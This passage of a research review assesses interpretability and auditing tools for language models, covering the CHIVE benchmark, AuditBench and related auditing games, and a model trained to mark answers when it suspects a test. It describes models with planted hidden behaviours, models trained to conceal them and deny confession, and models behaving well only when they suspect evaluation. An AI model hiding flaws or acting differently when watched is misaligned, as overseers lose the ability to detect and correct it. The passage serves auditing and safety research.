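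Asking the model worked best when the explanations were true, but was worse than having no extra evidence when they were false. RelP and the plain gradient raised accuracy by 2.6 to 6.4 points in all three settings, while SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably help. The margins of error on the accuracies are about 2 points, so the weaker tools can't be ranked with much confidence.

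The gains from gradients are harder to interpret because of a further baseline, an ordinary program that generates 200,000 decision trees, discards those that don't fit the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings, so with false explanations it practically tied with RelP without using the model's internals. The program has an advantage because its design assumes that the rule is a small tree. Still, its scores show that GPT-5.1 could have got more from the examples, and some of the uplift from gradients may have come from making it easier to reason about them. The evidence that gradients added information is stronger in the last column, where the program scored 68.0 and RelP 78.4.

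The uplift also depends on how hard the task is and on the number of examples. RelP's lead over the examples alone was 2.2 points for rules with one field, 6.5 for rules with two, and 3.6 for rules with four, where no method scored much above 60%. With three examples instead of ten, the lead was about 10 points.

### Why gradients helped

To find out what each tool was measuring, Zhong and colleagues used its output to score the importance of the five two-valued fields in the 80 car-buying models. They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores depended on the field, its value, and whether the model's rule used that field.

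Whether the rule used a field explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field and its value explained. The figure was 19% for the plain gradient and 2% for the logit lens, for which the identity of the field explained 47%. The lens tends to give the word "color" much the same score whether or not colour affects the decision, whereas a gradient measures how much the answer would change if the colour changed. Across all ten fields, RelP separated the fields in the rule from the others with an AUC of 0.90, while every SAE variant was at chance.

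The result fits the distinction between information a model contains and information it uses. It also reflects the choice of task, because the hidden rules depend on a few labelled inputs and attribution methods are designed to find the inputs that matter. The SAEs were trained on the original Gemma, which had never learned these rules, so there was little reason to expect a latent for any of them.

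Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent, Claude Code, try to build a better tool. Over about 25 hours and 78 variants, it improved on RelP by only 1–2 points, mostly within the margin of error. It discarded more than 45 ideas, including several that used SAE latents and attention weights.

### Predicting the effect of changing a prompt

A tool might do better on oddities that arise on their own than on planted rules, which are tidy. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE, a procedure that finds such oddities and tests what causes them. The team included developers of both activation oracles and NLAs, so it had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

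CHIVE generates its test cases as follows:

1. Sample 30 responses from the target model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, sample 30 new responses each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
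4. Have a judge check whether these experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard weak investigations.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The parameter names caused this error. When the agent renamed them `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

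Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, so that sampling noise rarely produced a wrong label. The false claims are plausible because the agent had selected those edits as worth trying. A model that wasn't shown the outcome wrote the description of each edit. Further filters removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that didn't reproduce, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma.

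The investigator is a predictor that sees the conversation, the behaviour, how often it occurs and the proposed edit, and gives a probability that the claim is true. If it has a tool, it can call it up to five times, each time on a stretch of the conversation that it chooses. The three tools are an activation oracle, an NLA and an SAE with labelled latents. The predictor can't change the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment whose result it has to predict.

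The table gives the AUROC of three different predictors on the claims about Gemma.

| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools didn't improve scores on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more calls or more tokens per call changed Opus's score by at most about a hundredth. Karvonen and colleagues also let Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings, but this didn't help either.

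### Why the descriptions didn't help

The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus switched its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, for an overall drop of about 2 points.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever said that one caused the other. Among 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues found only three for which any NLA description that Opus had requested did so. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the predictor could get the same information from the conversation, and adding the hints to its prediction raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

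Some descriptions misled the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". The user hadn't mentioned that channel, and Gemma had copied it from another tool's default setting in the prompt. Changing that default removed the behaviour. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions were about naming famous streamers. The predictor concluded that the default didn't matter, although it had leaned towards the right answer without the NLA.

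In another case, the NLA helped the predictor. Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that idea at every token of the explanation and never mentioned the surrounding code. This suggested that Gemma had memorised the association, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code.

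The same kinds of tool have done better on models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of a topic that appears nowhere in the prompt. An investigator can look for whatever seems out of place, such as the moon in a conversation about something else. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, among many other possible causes.

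CHIVE didn't test gradient attribution, the one approach that helped in Pando. Gradients estimate how a small change to the input affects the output, which is much closer to the question in CHIVE than describing what an activation contains. They might still fail, because replacing a word is a large change and gradients describe only very small ones.

### What a failure on CHIVE means for harder cases

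Nobody needs a tool to answer CHIVE's questions in practice, because anyone who can query the model can run the edit. Karvonen and colleagues defend the benchmark as a proxy, arguing that interpretability is most valuable where nothing else can check its answers, so any test with known answers has to use easier cases. They also acknowledge that some of the outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The result covers only tools that read activations. The missing causal links might be in the activations in a form these tools don't reveal, or finding them might require examining the model's weights.

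Sam Marks, one of the paper's authors, says in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a blog post about the work, that the test favours behavioural methods by construction, because its answers come from editing prompts and so concern editable features of the prompt. He expects interpretability to help most where such experiments are hard. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested, and it is very difficult to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill a person. But Marks also calls CHIVE a fair test. He thought the tools could plausibly have helped on it, and he lowered his opinion of them when they didn't.

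His objection narrows the conclusion but doesn't refute it. If a tool can't help identify a cause that is visible in the prompt, its causal claims need independent support when the cause is hidden. The blog post applies this to system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. A statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it viewed the bypass as wrong. Most such case studies don't report what an investigator would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell what the tool contributed.

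The usual reply is that these tools are for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this using four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. There were only four cases, and someone who knew the answer wrote the descriptions, which could have made the guessing easier. But getting a list of guesses from a language model takes almost no effort, and anyone who claims that a tool is good at suggesting hypotheses should compare its suggestions with such a list.

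### Auditing games

An auditing game tests hypothesis generation directly. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group has to find it. In a 2025 game organised by Marks and others at Anthropic, the model had learned to exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers during training, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the flaw. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

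This outcome is weak evidence of how much interpretability helped, because the teams consisted of different people and the successful ones could search the training data as well as the activations. The game also can't be repeated with the same players. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI investigator that can take their place, with tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and reading the model's internals. In one example, the investigator used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then checked the hypothesis.

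AuditBench extends the approach to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, faking solutions to impossible programming problems, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The milder method used good examples of evasive answers, and the stricter one also penalised confessions.

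The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with given words. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text outside the chat format. Each tool also has an assisted version, where a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts per call and returns all the results.

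| Tool in addition to chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0 |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three, unassisted | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The assisted tools clearly worked best, but the comparison doesn't give the agents equal budgets. The 25,000-token limit excludes tool outputs, so an agent with an assisted tool can see hundreds of responses that an agent without one would have to request individually. The unassisted versions didn't help, which suggests that the number and variety of prompts mattered a great deal. The right baseline for separating their effect from that of the unusual formats would be an assistant that sent 100 ordinary chat questions at a time.

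White-box tools helped only on some models. On models trained with documents and the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering, one of the five, scored 11 points below chat on these models, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On models trained with conversations and the same milder training, the average gain was only 0.9 points. On models with the stricter training, white-box tools made the agent 3.5 to 3.8 points worse on average. A test on only the first kind of model would have shown a substantial improvement.

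### From a tool's output to a correct answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent, mainly to speed up development. In one test, Claude Haiku was given a tool's output in a single prompt and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether individual outputs were strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons for this.

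Agents often didn't use the tools, or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have used anyway.

Noisy output also distracted agents from productive work. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents followed up on these false admissions. Agents that read the Petri transcripts questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone.

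Finally, evidence is easier to recognise when one already knows the answer. One model faked programming solutions by hard-coding the expected test results, and the SAE showed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knows about the hard-coding can see how these latents relate to it, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the connection.

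When one tool helped, others often helped more. For example, on one model that was sceptical of laws on AI, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE latents, which pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion.

These results come from one fairly small investigator model and one main target model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same outputs. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find in activations, which would favour white-box tools and make their modest results here more discouraging.

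### When a model recognises a test without saying so

Marks's main example is a model that behaves well because it suspects a test, so its behaviour alone is a poor guide. Developers usually measure such suspicion by looking for it in the model's written reasoning. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite an example from the UK AI Security Institute in which this measure is misleading. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

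To test whether an interpretability tool can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, researchers need to know when the model has that suspicion. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the section sign (§) to its answer whenever it thinks it is being tested. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that does this, then on edited examples to stop it from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning.

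The sign responds to what the model is told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers. That rate rose to 94% when the model was told it was being evaluated and fell to zero when it was told it wasn't. On multiple-choice exam questions, the sign appeared almost every time. But it mainly tracks whether a prompt looks like a test question. Across about 3,200 prompts, its correlation with the original model's remarks about test questions was 0.42, while its correlation with that model's remarks about the intent behind a request was −0.09. The original model remarked on intent mostly in safety tests, where the sign was rarer, so the sign is a poor guide to suspicion in those tests.

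Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens, and an activation oracle. They built all of these on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the sign means. They then applied them to activations from before the sign appeared. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method at its best position, just before the model starts reasoning.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
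|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The Jacobian lens came closest, scoring above chance on three of the four sets, but its lead depends on which words it looks for. The best version used an extended list of words about evaluation and deployment, while a readout based on Anthropic's had a median score of 0.53. Picking the best of 22 versions after seeing the scores also makes the lens look better than it would in a real audit, where nobody has the labels.

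Detecting and steering again gave different results for a direction built by contrasting prompts about evaluation with prompts about deployment. The direction was no better than chance as a detector, with a median of 0.49. But steering along it towards evaluation raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way reduced the rate to almost zero.

A low score could also mean that the reading was taken too early, since the model may recognise some tests only while it is reasoning. A probe trained on the sign itself, using some of the model's own answers, would help to show how much information each position contains. This probe would be useless for auditing other models, but its score would serve as a ceiling for the other methods.

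The high scores should also be compared with a baseline. On BBH, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97, better than any of the three methods in the table. On the other sets, the methods should have to outperform a language model investigator that reads only the prompt, because the model being studied reacts to wording that looks like a test.

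## Noise in the scores and rival explanations that fit equally well

The best of 22 readouts of the Jacobian lens will look good partly by luck. A single comparison between two methods can also come out wrong, because many scores depend on random choices, such as which latents to label or how to split the data for a probe. Repeating the evaluation reduces this error, but it doesn't help when two different explanations fit the evidence equally well, which is common even in very small networks.

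### Repeated runs on one SAE

Researchers who propose a new kind of SAE usually compare it with older ones on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of its scores. Four are RAVEL, automated interpretation, and two versions of sparse probing, one using 5 datasets and the other using the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The other two measure whether removing a few latents has a specific effect.

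Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe, such as one that has learned to use gender as a shortcut for profession. The researcher removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on data where gender and profession are independent. With $A$ for the accuracy on that test,

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

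where the fair probe learned from data without the correlation. If the biased probe scores 60%, the fair one scores 90%, and removing the latents raises the biased one to 75%, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of four professions. The researcher removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe, then subtracts the other three probes' average loss of accuracy from that probe's loss. If the "nurse" probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 4 on average, the score is 0.16.

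Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds on the same published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The SAE never changed, so any variation came from the evaluation. If a score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt2$. With a known $\sigma$, a difference would need to exceed $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma$ to be significant at the 5% level. But five runs give only a rough estimate $s$, so the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom replaces 1.96 with 2.776:

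$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt2 \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For automated interpretation, $s$ is 0.004, so two SAEs must differ by about 0.016 before a single run of each can separate them.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
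| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. Averaging several runs of each SAE makes smaller differences reliable. By Chanin's formula, the 0.016 for automated interpretation falls to about 0.009 with three runs and 0.006 with five, though his text gives smaller multipliers that don't match the formula. The standard deviations varied by up to a factor of two between SAEs, so the table is only a rough guide for other cases.

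The noise also depends on the number of latents scored. When Chanin scored 200 latents instead of the usual 1,000, the standard deviation for automated interpretation was about 0.01. Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 latents, so the gap of 0.02 between their trained SAE and the soft-frozen control could easily be noise.

### Scores during training

Training should improve an SAE, so a score that falls during training is suspect. Chanin trained four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points in training. The scores for probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL editing rose. TPP fell in all four SAEs when $N$ was 50 or more, and SCR fell in two of the four even at its standard setting of $N = 10$.

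He then trained four SAEs that differed in only one setting, with three random seeds for each, because most proposed improvements are about as small as that difference. The setting, rather than the seed or the time of scoring, explained more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores. Pure noise would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand times. The seven were four basic measures, such as reconstruction error, along with RAVEL editing and two versions of probing on the 113 datasets.

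The four basic measures ranked the four variants in the same order for every seed, so the variants did differ in some respects. They may still have been about equally good, in which case no score should separate them. The rankings from the other scores also differed from one another, with an average correlation of 0.44 on the very different SAEs and only 0.08 on the similar ones.

On nine scores, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. This adds little to the case against those scores, as Chanin acknowledges, because three random picks from four variants would all differ 37.5% of the time.

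### Scores against known features

A score can be stable and rise during training while measuring the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he could calculate. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides synthetic activations with 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. About 34 directions are active at a time. Most of the directions are arranged in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together, just as a golden retriever is always a dog and never a poodle.

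The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The main measure of quality, MCC, pairs each latent's direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $d_{i(j)}$ so that the total similarity is as large as possible, and takes the average:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_j \lvert w_j \cdot d_{i(j)} \rvert.$$

None of the five SAE designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested found the true directions perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs came closest, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations well without learning the true directions. So although reconstruction is the score that varies least across seeds, it is a poor guide to which SAE has found the true directions.

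For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data and calculated the rank correlation between MCC and each benchmark score that can be computed without real text.

| Score | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for a single feature (1 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of features (1 and 16) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10 and 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 and 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

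Chanin recommends dropping both TPP and SCR. The case against TPP is clear, since at its standard setting it is very noisy and unrelated to quality. The case against SCR is less clear, because its correlation of 0.65 at $N = 10$ is better than some of the figures for probing. However, a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true directions, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often or how strongly the features were active. Those figures come from only five SAEs per version, but a score that changes sign with $N$ is hard to use in any case.

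Chanin also shuffled the directions of a real SAE, so that each latent was active on the same text as before but pointed in an unrelated direction. Probing and automated interpretation scores hardly changed, because they depend only on when latents are active. TPP, SCR and RAVEL all fell sharply. An evaluation that drops TPP and SCR therefore still needs RAVEL or some other test of the directions.

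### The cost of trying many variants

The smallest reliable difference applies to one planned comparison. If a researcher runs $m$ independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has a real effect, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.95^m.$$

If a technique has no real effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Variants of one technique usually share data, so their results aren't independent and the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

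Choosing the best-scoring variant also inflates the measured effect. Suppose 20 variants are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score will be about 0.037 too high on average. That advantage is expected to disappear on new data, so the final score should come from held-out data that played no part in choosing the variant. If the researcher adjusts the technique after seeing that score, the held-out data becomes tuning data.

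When many results matter at once, the researcher can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number. With 20 tests and a level of 0.05, each p-value must be below 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false success to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false results among those accepted. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th is at most $0.05k/20$, and accepts the first $k$. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni accepts one result and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts three.

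Méloux and colleagues found correlations with sentiment in a random BERT, and they expect either correction to remove them. But neither correction can remove an effect that is also much larger than chance in a random network, so the random-network test is still necessary.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a related method, knockoffs, to find which of 512 SAE latents in Pythia-70M carry information about sentiment. The method builds an artificial copy of each latent that keeps its correlations with the other latents but has no link of its own to the label. It selects a latent only if the latent is clearly more strongly linked to the label than its copy is. This selected 129 latents, with a target of at most 10% false selections, or about 13. That guarantee assumes the latents' values follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is questionable because they are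 often exactly zero. Here, "real" means that a latent carries the information, whether or not the model uses it.

Choosing examples for a paper is a form of selection too. If a technique describes 10% of 16,384 latents well, its developer has more than 1,600 good examples to choose from. Showing only ten of those would hide the failures, while a random sample of 50 latents would include about 45 failures.

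### A neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

Even randomly chosen neurons can mislead if all the text comes from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated a neuron in each of four collections of text. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

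The researchers then compared randomly chosen neurons with random directions in the same layer. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

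Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction within a region tend to be neighbours, so they have something in common. A clear pattern in one collection is therefore weak evidence about the neuron. Some directions did track the same words across collections, but identifying them requires comparing collections.

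SAE latents and circuits carry the same risk. The "living room" latent failed on French text, and according to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

### SAEs from different random seeds

Training adds another source of chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. Only 30% of latents were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. Across nine of the Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents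 in any one appeared in none of the others.

Latents without a counterpart in another training run had lower interpretation scores on average, but many had good descriptions. A convincing description therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same latent. Larger dictionaries shared fewer latents across runs, and SAEs that use the older sparsity penalty shared more than TopK SAEs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 to study which latents fail to reappear from one SAE to another. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less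 than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed.

Two SAEs can also describe the same part of the activations with different directions. Suppose one has latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and the other has latents along

$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2).$$

These are also perpendicular and span the same space, but each has a cosine similarity of at most 0.67 with any axis, so no latent counts as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability is of this kind. They found that the unstable latents of different SAEs span similar regions, but those regions cover roughly 60% of the dimensions, so they would overlap a good deal by chance. Their stronger evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked about as well on another.

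Stability doesn't guarantee a correct description either. Every SAE trained on the two-value network could learn the same four corner latents and still miss the one variable that drives the output.

### Whether the evidence picks out one explanation

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are always equal in that network. Then "the output is $2a$" and "the output is $2b$" both fit every observation, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Here, we can't identify which variable drives the output from ordinary inputs, but we can by patching, because changing $b$ alone leaves the output unchanged.

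Patching doesn't always settle which explanation is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

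In one study, researchers first searched for circuits by removing every possible combination of a network's parts, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, but often several labels fit the same neuron. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1 could represent OR with a cut-off of 0.5 or AND with a cut-off of 1.5. Later neurons ruled out some combinations of labels, but an average of 535.8 per circuit remained, or 45,543 in total.

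They started with two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The flexible maps that fit random networks are a more extreme form of this problem.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm approach. No network had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

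These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so it rules out few explanations, and two circuits count separately even if they differ by one unnecessary neuron. It is more serious that two different algorithms both passed a causal test perfectly. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in the final layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers had only three neurons each, so this is little evidence about large models.

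Later work on language models has given mixed results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, because a large network has so many possible circuits that some must add up to nearly the same output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable, a more serious problem for anyone who has to submit one to a regulator. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

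### One true mechanism or a useful model

Whether rival explanations are a problem depends on what an explanation is for. On one view, a technique succeeds only if it finds the mechanism the network actually uses. Some hopes for safety depend on finding that mechanism. For example, a list of a model's features could prove that the model will never lie only if the list were complete and correct. Paulo and Belrose argue that such hopes assume a single objective set of features, and they see an SAE's dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations.

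Méloux and colleagues, in the paper on dead salmons, defend the other view, that an explanation is a simplified model of the network, judged by how well it supports prediction and control. The researcher specifies a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, including questions about interventions, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted explanations, and a measure $D$ of error. The best explanation is then

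$$\arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}}\ \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{answer from } e,\ \text{answer from the network})\big].$$

If two explanations answer all these questions equally well, either will do. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions, so physicists use both without having to decide which is true. Explanations at different levels of detail needn't compete either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique because each depends on a chosen level of abstraction.

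Méloux, Portet and colleagues suggest that the dispute over the subspace illusion stems from these different aims, since a DAS direction can be useful for prediction and control whatever mechanism the network normally uses. That is a fair defence of using the direction to change an output. But a successful patch doesn't answer another question about the network, which is whether the MLP contributes when nobody patches it.

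The pragmatic view therefore depends heavily on the choice of $\mu$. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request in a set of tests. It might refuse because the request is dangerous or because it represents the request as a test. If every dangerous request in $\mu$ also looks like a test, the two explanations get the same score, although they predict opposite behaviour once the model is in use. People on either side of the philosophical disagreement would need the same experiment to choose between them. It would use either a dangerous request that the model doesn't represent as a test, or an intervention that removes that representation and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.
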